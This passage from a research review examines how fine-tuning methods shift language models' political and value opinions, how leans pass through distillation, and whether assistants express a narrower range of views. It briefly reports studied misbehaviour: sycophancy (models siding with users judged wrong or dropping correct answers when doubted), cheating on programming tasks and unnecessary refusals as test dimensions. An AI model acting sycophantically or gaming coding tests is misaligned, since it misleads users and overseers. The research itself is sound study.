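The researchers repeated the experiment with models that wrote out their reasoning before choosing an option. For SFT and DPO, GPT-5.4 wrote 60 to 120 words of first-person reasoning to support each answer. In GRPO, the models wrote their own.

The model's agreement then closely followed the proportions in the training data, with little or no amplification on the questions the data covered. On other questions, the training data had less influence than before.

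But the models weren't more open to both sides of any one question. After reasoning, their confidence was close to 1 for every mixture. The opening words of the reasoning may commit the model to one side, and that side may vary from question to question roughly in line with the data. Reasoning would then be a little like drawing answers at random in the right proportions, though someone who repeated a question might get the same answer each time.

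### Opinions or option numbers

The models had partly learned to answer with particular numbers rather than to express opinions. When Liu and colleagues listed the options in reverse order, the effect of the mixture usually reversed too, so that models trained on more Democratic answers agreed more with Republicans. Replacing the numbers with letters also weakened the effect, only modestly after SFT alone but much more after the other training methods.

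This habit might explain some of the apparent spillover. On 67% of the covered religion questions, the evangelicals' majority answer had a higher number than the other group's. If the uncovered questions were similar, a model could score as more evangelical just by choosing higher numbers. Bhatia and colleagues avoided this problem by grading free text.

Because the experiment reduces each group to its majority answer, a model with an agreement score of 1.0 is more uniform than any real group of Democrats. Every dataset also contained only two groups' answers, so the results don't show what happens to a third view held by a few per cent of people.

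### Correcting a one-sided model

To test whether later training can remove a lean, Liu and colleagues first used SFT to train eleven versions of Llama 3.1 8B on the different party mixtures. The versions' agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. The researchers then trained each version further on every mixture.

The table gives the share of opposing-party examples needed to bring the two most extreme versions back to rough balance (an agreement score between 0.4 and 0.6).

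| First round of SFT | Second SFT | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only Republican answers | 50% | 70% | Not reached, even at 100% |
| Only Democratic answers | 50% | Between 60% and 70% | 80% or more |

A second round of SFT on roughly balanced data restored balance in all eleven versions, and also in Qwen3 and OLMo 2. DPO on balanced data changed the models only slightly. Removing a stronger lean with DPO required a larger majority of opposing examples.

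The Republican model got this result under GRPO because a model learns nothing when none of its answers scores better than average. If it gives the Republican answer all eight times and the target is Democratic, every answer gets zero reward. This can happen even if every target in the dataset is Democratic.

Models that went through both DPO and GRPO were often the hardest to correct. When GRPO came last, 4 of the 11 Llama versions, 5 of the Qwen3 versions and 8 of the OLMo 2 versions did not reach balance with any mixture. When DPO came last, the numbers were 3, 7 and 0. These models had gone through two rounds of training on the original mixture before the attempt to correct them, while the models in the table had gone through only one, so the extra round may explain some of the difficulty.

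SFT also had the advantage of larger updates, because its learning rate was 40 times that of DPO and GRPO. With a higher learning rate, DPO might need fewer opposing examples.

The first round of training still affected models after later training had reversed their lean. The researchers trained Llama models on 40 more examples with the opposing party's answers, then tested them on other questions. Among answers that had matched the preferred party, 20% to 26% switched to the other party's answer in models that had been trained to favour the same party in both of two stages, compared with 35% to 37% in models whose second stage had reversed their lean. After three stages, the gap was much larger, at 25% to 28% compared with 62% to 83%. Two models with the same agreement score can therefore differ in how easily a little more training changes their answers.

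### Whether preference optimisation changes opinions

Bhatia and colleagues found that preference optimisation rarely changes the stances set by SFT, which seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' finding that DPO can make a balanced model lean strongly to one side.

Differences in the data explain most of this. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, every DPO pair set one group's answer against the other's. In UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, the two answers in a pair usually take similar stances. When Bhatia and colleagues used opposed answers, DPO strongly changed their models' stances too. Both studies also found that DPO changes some starting models' stances more than others'.

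The results for reinforcement learning are harder to compare because the studies used different methods and starting points. After SFT on a 50/50 mixture, a model will often produce both groups' answers, so GRPO can reinforce either. The WildChat-trained models mostly gave neutral answers, so PPO had far fewer opinionated answers to reinforce.

*Where do LLM values come from?* suggests that ordinary preference data can also change some of a model's values. The study tested Olmo 3 7B after each stage of training, using 43,960 queries that each involved a choice between two values. The model's ranking of 265 values changed most during DPO and the SFT stage that taught it to follow instructions. The ranking changed less during an earlier SFT stage on reasoning, and least during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

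After DPO, the model gave less weight to safety-related values, many of which are closely tied to whether it refuses a request. Preference data can therefore contain a strong contrast between refusing and complying even if both answers in most pairs take the same stance on immigration. A developer would have to check the contrast separately for each kind of value.

Both controlled studies used open models with at most 8 billion parameters. The best evidence from much larger models concerns safety rather than opinions. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* applied only SFT to the base versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. On tests of harmful answers, unnecessary refusals and cheating on programming tasks, these models behaved much like the finished products. The researchers caution that this may not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini.

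### Passing a lean to another model

Developers often use distillation, which means training a small model (the student) on answers written by a larger one (the teacher). Liu and colleagues tested whether a student also picks up its teacher's opinions when the training data contain no questions about opinions.

The researchers chose pairs of Llama 3.1 8B teachers that leaned toward opposite groups. On covered questions, the agreement scores of paired teachers differed by an average of 62.8 percentage points. Each teacher answered 5,000 questions from one of three ordinary datasets, which tested common sense, general knowledge or school mathematics. The researchers then trained three small student models on the answers and compared students whose teachers leaned opposite ways.

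| Student | Gap on covered questions | Gap on uncovered questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.6 points | 3.8 points |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5 points | 1.0 point |
| OLMo 2 1B | 5.6 points | 3.8 points |

The students leaned in the same direction as their teachers, but on covered questions the gap between students was only 2% to 9% as large as the gap between teachers. Differences of a few points can arise by chance between training runs. But the average gap was positive for every student, dataset, pair of groups and method of training the teacher, which is stronger evidence than any single gap.

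Students copying their teachers' preference for certain option numbers could explain only part of the effect. On the common-sense questions, which had two numbered options, the share of "1" answers ranged from 13% to 95% depending on the teacher. But the lean also passed to students trained on general-knowledge questions with lettered options and on written solutions to mathematics problems.

The teacher and student also did not have to come from the same model family. OLMo 2 had the largest gap on covered questions, although the teachers were Llama models.

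The data contained no opinionated examples, so filtering them out wouldn't have prevented this transfer. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail?* describes a similar difficulty with Gemini, where removing SFT examples that showed an unwanted trait often worked poorly. A developer who trains one model on another's answers would therefore need to test the trained model's opinions directly, even if the training data are all about mathematics.

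## Whether fine-tuned models express a narrower range of views

Most of the evidence on amplification comes from small models answering survey questions. People who use an assistant read written answers, usually one at a time, and it is harder to tell whether fine-tuning has narrowed the range of views in these answers.

The belief that fine-tuned models express a narrower range of views dates mainly from 2023. Santurkar and colleagues found that an OpenAI model fine-tuned on human feedback typically put over 99% of its probability on one answer to a survey question. *PERSPECTRA* (Nie, Omoomi and colleagues, 2026) cites two related findings from the same period. Durmus and colleagues found that probability was similarly concentrated on survey questions from many countries, and Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF made outputs less diverse across a range of tasks.

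However, diverse outputs don't necessarily express diverse opinions. Two summaries of an article can share hardly any wording and still make the same points. The survey results measure opinions more directly, but they come from multiple-choice answers, not free text.

### Variety across answers and within one answer

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) defines distributional pluralism as a model's answers, taken together, matching the proportions of views in a population, and Overton pluralism as a single answer setting out all the reasonable views. The latter is named after the Overton window, the range of positions that people treat as acceptable in public debate.

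A model's answers can vary from one to the next without any single answer covering a range of views, and the reverse is also possible. If 60% of the answers support a proposal and 40% oppose it, the split may match the population's, but each user reads only one side. Users can see both sides when every answer describes the disagreement, even though the answers don't vary.

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that fine-tuning mostly replaces distributional pluralism with Overton pluralism. They compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on 434 short questions about disputed subjects, such as whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's ark. They collected five answers to each question from each version, and GPT-4 labelled every answer "yes", "no", "both" or "other". The base model mostly answered yes or no, while the chat version mostly presented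 both sides and was more consistent across its five answers to a question.

The researchers also checked whether the chat version had dropped anything useful. On 50 open-ended questions, such as how to improve time management, GPT-4 rated how helpful each base answer was and how fully a chat answer covered its content. The base answers that the chat version did not cover were mostly unhelpful.

This is good evidence that a fall in variety across answers can overstate what users lose, but weaker evidence that no opinions disappeared. Advice about time management is rarely controversial, and GPT-4 may rate an unusual view as unhelpful because a base model expressed it badly. On yes-or-no questions, an answer that covers two positions counts as "both", even if people hold more than two.

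Prompting a base model to behave like an assistant produced part of the change without any fine-tuning. Lake and colleagues put three example questions and answers in the base model's prompt and left its weights alone. On the disputed questions, the average word overlap between its answers rose from 0.17 to 0.23, compared with 0.36 for the chat version. On the open-ended questions, it rose from 0.11 to 0.24, compared with 0.34. Prompting therefore produced between about a third and a little over half of the increase. These shares are rough because the chat version's answers were much longer, and long texts share more words by chance.

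### Counting the views in an answer

Measuring Overton pluralism requires a list of the views people hold. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, built one from a survey of 1,208 people chosen to represent the US population. Each participant wrote an opinion on three of 60 questions and voted on other participants' statements. Participants also read answers by eight models and rated from 1 to 5 how well each represented their perspective.

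The researchers grouped participants who voted alike and treated each group as one viewpoint. An answer covers a viewpoint if the people in that group give it an average rating of at least 4. The score for a question is then

coverage = viewpoints covered / all viewpoints

A second version weights each viewpoint by the number of people who hold it. On gun control, for example, participants held six viewpoints. An answer that covered only the call for stricter laws (61% of participants) and one mixed position (5%) would score 0.33 without weights and 0.66 with them.

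| | Unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| An answer that covers one viewpoint (the largest, for the weighted score) | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| Average of the eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| All eight models' answers combined | 0.69 | 0.77 |

The individual models scored between 0.35 and 0.41 without weights, so a typical answer covered a little over two viewpoints in six. A model could have beaten the weighted average by satisfying only the largest group on each question, so the models often failed to represent that group. Chance may explain part of this, because if typical ratings are below 4, a small group's average will cross the threshold by luck more often than a large group's.

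The test's strictness also lowers the scores. A participant whose view gets one paragraph out of six may rate the answer a 3. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar objection to the automated version of the benchmark, in which a language model predicts the ratings. The model is instructed to judge whether the whole answer represents one user's view, which favours one-sided answers over answers that list several views.

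A more lenient test gives much higher scores. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) counts a value as covered if the model mentions it at all when discussing a clinical decision. Coverage averaged 0.85 when weighted by physicians' own choices. The difference between mentioning a view and satisfying the people who hold it may explain much of the gap, though the subject matter was also simpler because each case offered only two choices.

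These results don't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested only finished assistants, all of them now at least a year old. The closest comparison is between two Llama models. Llama 4 covered fewer viewpoints than Llama 3.3, although Meta says it shows a strong political lean half as often. The two models also differ in size, design and pretraining, so the narrower coverage may have nothing to do with Meta's attempt to reduce bias.

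An answer can be neutral without covering many viewpoints. For example, a vague centrist answer may not represent anyone's views. Among seven models that other people had rated for political slant, those that covered more viewpoints tended to seem more slanted (the correlation between coverage and neutrality was −0.41). With only seven models, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance.

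A high coverage score has its own weakness, since a model could earn one by listing every position it can think of. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends a second measure:

validity = views in the answer that people hold / all views in the answer

An answer that lists 30 positions, including all six that people hold, has a coverage of 1 but a validity of only 0.2.

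### Five companies' models, one argument

*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,039 short human-written essays from 195 *New York Times* debates with essays that five models from different companies wrote on the same questions. Another model judged whether the main arguments in each pair of essays were substantially the same.

In samples of equal size, 65.3% of the human arguments matched no other argument in the debate, compared with 3.4% of the models'. One debate asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models argued for maintaining basic hygiene without anxiously pursuing sterility. Two of the nine human writers agreed, while others argued that standards of hygiene differ between cultures or that washing rituals are really a search for the sacred.

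The 3.4% exaggerates how uniform the models are. Each person contributed one essay, but the researchers reduced each model's several essays to one representative argument, which removed any variety within that model. The figure therefore mainly shows that different companies' models tend to make the same argument. The human writers also weren't typical, because the newspaper invited them, presumably in part for their differences.

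Asking each model to write a set of essays that differed as much as possible helped a lot. Between 45% (GPT) and 82% (Gemini) of the arguments within a set were then unique, but each model still recovered only 50% to 55% of the distinct human arguments. Together, the five models recovered 74%, including 98% of the arguments made by several people and 68% of those made by only one.

Between 48% and 60% of the models' arguments matched something a human writer had said. This is a strict test of validity because each debate has only about five writers, and an argument that none of them made may still be common among the public.

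Much of the apparent narrowness therefore came from the prompt, which asked for a single essay. The arguments that were still missing could have been lost in fine-tuning or could be rare in the pretraining text. Kim and colleagues had no base models to compare, so they could not tell which. Their human-preference evaluators favoured common arguments, so fine-tuning on such judgments would reward a model for repeating those arguments and could narrow its range further.

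The models' essays were also less forceful. On questions with two clear sides, 63% took a strong stance, compared with 76% of the human essays. Asking the models for variety brought their balance between the two sides close to that of the human essays.

When writing book reviews, a model can also do well on one kind of pluralism and poorly on the other. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (Majer, Šnajder and Tutek, 2026) grouped sentences from readers' reviews by the point they made, then looked for the same points in reviews written by models. With certain prompts, some models covered nearly every point readers made, but they mentioned the rarer points far less often than readers did. Assigning the model a different invented character for each review made the reviews more varied. In this study, a developer who checked only whether each view ever appeared would find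 little wrong, but a user who read a few reviews would rarely see the less common views.

### Twenty respondents per country

Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, measured the same models before and after fine-tuning on real people's opinions. They used the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world about subjects such as religion and trust. They trained the models for one epoch on the answers of 20 respondents per country, then asked six models to answer 31 questions as people of various ages, classes and education levels from 14 countries.

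Alignment measured how closely each answer matched that of the real person the model was imitating. Diversity was the average difference between the answers of characters from different countries, on a scale from 0 to 100. In every model, alignment rose, by 1.7 to 11.9 points, and diversity fell.

| Model | Diversity before and after | Options used per question | Answers matching the most common human choice |
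|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 17.5 to 5.7 | 2.5 to 1.1 | 41% to 48% |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.6 to 10.0 | 2.1 to 1.5 | 41% to 58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5 to 3.9 | 2.3 to 1.7 | 42% to 57% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2 to 5.1 | 2.7 to 1.1 | 41% to 56% |
| Qwen3 4B | 21.3 to 10.0 | 2.4 to 1.4 | 39% to 52% |
| Mistral 7B | 26.9 to 5.7 | 2.6 to 1.2 | 40% to 55% |
| Human respondents | 37.9 | 3.6 | 50% |

In Zhang and colleagues' results, the fine-tuned Gemma 2 gave nearly the same answer to a question whichever character it was playing, but that answer was the most common human choice only about half the time. These results only partly support their conclusion that the models settle on the majority's answer.

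One question was how much respondents trust people of another nationality. Among the human respondents, 53.8% chose "somewhat", 26.9% "not very much" and 15.4% the option below that. Nearly all the fine-tuned models chose "not very much" every time. The researchers suggest that this answer is a safe compromise because it is close to most people's views. But if the remaining 4% of people chose the highest level of trust, always answering "somewhat" would have scored 79 out of 100 on the study's measure of similarity to the human answers, compared with 74 for "not very much".

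The scoring method partly explains why better alignment comes with lower diversity. A model that must guess one person's answer scores best by always giving the most likely one, so its alignment score can rise even as it represents the population less accurately.

Because the questions and characters stayed the same, fine-tuning is the obvious cause of the fall in diversity. Decoding may have magnified the fall if the models always gave their most likely answer. All six models had already been instruction-tuned, and their answers were less diverse than people's from the start. The experiment therefore shows what further fine-tuning on a small opinion dataset can do, but not how much diversity the models had lost in training from base model to assistant.

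### Claims compared with a web search

In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) measured the range of claims about the world made by 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025. Each model wrote on 155 topics, answering 200 differently worded requests for each. The researchers split the answers into 70 million claims and grouped those with the same meaning.

Their measure of diversity is e raised to the power of the entropy, computed with natural logarithms. It gives the number of equally common claims that would have the same entropy. Ten equally common claims score 10. If one of the ten makes up 91% of the total and the other nine make up 1% each, the score is about 1.6.

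Newer models made more varied claims than older ones in every family except Qwen. But even GPT-5, the most diverse model, had an average diversity score of 2,621, compared with 3,110 for the top 40 pages of a Google search. The search pages were therefore 18.7% more diverse than GPT-5, which makes GPT-5 about 16% less diverse than the pages. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) wrongly describes GPT-5 as 18.7% less diverse. The true gap is probably larger, because the correction for sample size disadvantaged the search pages.

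All 27 models were fine-tuned assistants, so the comparison with Google can't isolate fine-tuning. The improvement over time does show that a model can go through fine-tuning and still produce a wider range of claims than its predecessors. Other influences were clearly at work:

- **Sources:** Letting a model read web pages before answering raised its score from about 940 to 1,600 on average.
- **Size:** Small models were more diverse than large ones. Wright and colleagues suggest that large models memorise more of their training text and so repeat the same claims.
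- **Language:** For five of eight countries, answers in English matched the English Wikipedia better than the local one. No country showed the reverse. The pretraining text is a likely cause.
- **Decoding:** The researchers excluded the least likely continuations at each step, up to about a tenth of the probability, which probably removed some rare claims.

Varied claims don't necessarily reflect varied opinions, since a model could make hundreds of different claims about nuclear weapons and still favour disarmament every time. The measure also counts false claims the same as true ones.

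Direct comparisons are more informative about the step from base model to assistant. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) separates three causes of lost diversity: gaps in the training text, models' tendency to overproduce whatever is common in that text, and fine-tuning. It cites research in which fine-tuned models showed less conceptual diversity than their base versions, and other work that traces the loss to the fine-tuning data rather than decoding. Together with Lake and colleagues' results, these findings make it likely that fine-tuning reduces variety across answers, but they don't establish how many reasonable views disappear altogether.

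### Restoring range with little data

A small dataset might also widen the range of views a model expresses. Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2025), in *Towards Low-Resource Alignment to Diverse Perspectives with Sparse Feedback*, tried this with 50 samples per perspective, without changing the model's weights. They ran the model on each sample twice, once with a comment written from that perspective and once without, and used a sparse autoencoder to record the difference in the model's internal activity. They then averaged these differences and added the average to the model's activity when it answered new questions.

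On survey questions from many countries, the distance between the model's answer distribution and the human one fell from 0.345 to 0.291 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.414 to 0.289 in Gemma 2 9B. But for Gemma, putting three examples in the prompt worked about as well by this measure, at 0.290.

The distance alone is misleading here, because a model can evidently move closer to the human distribution on average while almost never favouring the most common human answer. With the three examples, Gemma scored only 1 out of 100 at identifying that answer, compared with 42 for the steered model.

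Steering also needs an autoencoder already trained for the model, and it made nonsensical output more common. For the survey questions, Luo and colleagues used comments written by other language models, so the 50 samples weren't 50 people's opinions. They worked with base models, so they showed how to add perspectives before fine-tuning, not how to recover views that fine-tuning had removed.

Another approach is to give each group its own model. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, adapted four models to 13 American groups defined by politics, gender, education, income or marital status. This took far more data, between 13,500 and 28,170 pairs of answers per group. In each pair, the preferred answer expressed the group's most common opinion.

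DPO worked best. On questions where the groups' most common answers differed, the share of cases in which a model chose its own group's answer rose from 29% to 41%. Models chose another group's answer in 28% of cases, about as often as before. They already matched Democrats better than Republicans, and the gap roughly doubled.

Training also changed how readily the models agreed with users, a tendency called sycophancy. For instance, the researchers tested whether a model would side with people whom a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong, and whether it would abandon a correct answer when a user doubted it. The models were not told the user's group in any of these tests. Some kinds of agreement became more common and others less common, depending on the group. Averaging all the tests would have hidden most of these changes because they partly cancelled out.

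Thirteen models, each trained on one group's opinions, would together express a wider range of views than one model does. But each would have learned only its group's most common opinions, so it would still leave out minority views within that group. Changing the training objective addresses this problem more directly, for example by setting separate weights for varied output and for staying close to the starting model.

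### Whether narrowing is a harm

Less variety is sometimes an improvement, since one correct answer to a sum is better than ten different ones. The argument that narrowing is harmful depends on three premises: people rely on models for information about contested subjects, the missing views are reasonable, and people don't find them elsewhere.

The claim that people rely on chatbots is the easiest to support. Dustin Wright, who led the Copenhagen study, told the University of Copenhagen that chatbots are changing "which knowledge we have access to". Kim and colleagues also cite experiments in which text from language models shifted readers' beliefs.

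But users can ask a model for other views after its first answer, and the request for varied essays recovered about half of the human arguments. They have to know that something is missing, however, and stating their own beliefs can narrow the answer. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* compared models' answers with the range of claims people made in real discussions. The models covered less of that range when given the user's beliefs. A user who says "I think this policy is a mistake" may therefore get fewer arguments for the policy.

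Showing that the missing views are reasonable is harder. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues quote it, accepts an answer if the evidence for it is "suggestive, but inconclusive" or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. These tests can conflict. Many people believe that vaccines cause autism, although research has refuted the claim, and a model that presented this as one reasonable view among several could put children at risk. Some minority views also call for violence. A developer who removes such answers narrows the model's range of views on purpose but leaves few users worse off.

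Rios-Sialer argues that rare cases are often the most informative, as with outliers in science or unusual patterns that expose a security flaw. If so, homogenisation harms everyone, including the minorities who go unheard. This is a reason to keep examining rare views, but it isn't evidence that any particular one is right.

The objection about false and dangerous views doesn't apply to every view the models omit. The idea that hygiene standards depend on culture is neither refuted nor dangerous, yet the models left it out of their ordinary essays. A developer can reject claims that the evidence contradicts and still include different judgments about what matters. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* points out that which views are included depends on who proposes them and who decides which are defensible.

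The Copenhagen results count against the third premise. If an ordinary web search returns a wider range of claims than any of the models, people can still find the missing ones. Switching between assistants also helps, since combining the eight models' answers raised coverage from 0.39 to 0.69. But neither remedy is guaranteed to work. Search engines increasingly put an AI summary above the links, and Wright and colleagues warn that the advantage of searching could disappear if models write much of the web. Models from different companies also tend to make the same main argument, so a second assistant often repeats it.

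Even someone who accepts all three premises may not want a model to copy the proportions of opinion in a population. If 5% of people hold a view and the model expresses it in 5% of its answers, a user who asks once has a 95% chance of not seeing it. Nearly everyone reads the majority's case, and if it persuades some of them, the majority grows. The proportions also depend on which population the developer picks.

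An answer that sets out every reasonable view avoids this, since the 5% view appears each time. But it can mislead by giving a fringe position as much room as a widely held one. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* suggests stating how much support or certainty each answer has, but notes that the models of 2024 struggled to do so.
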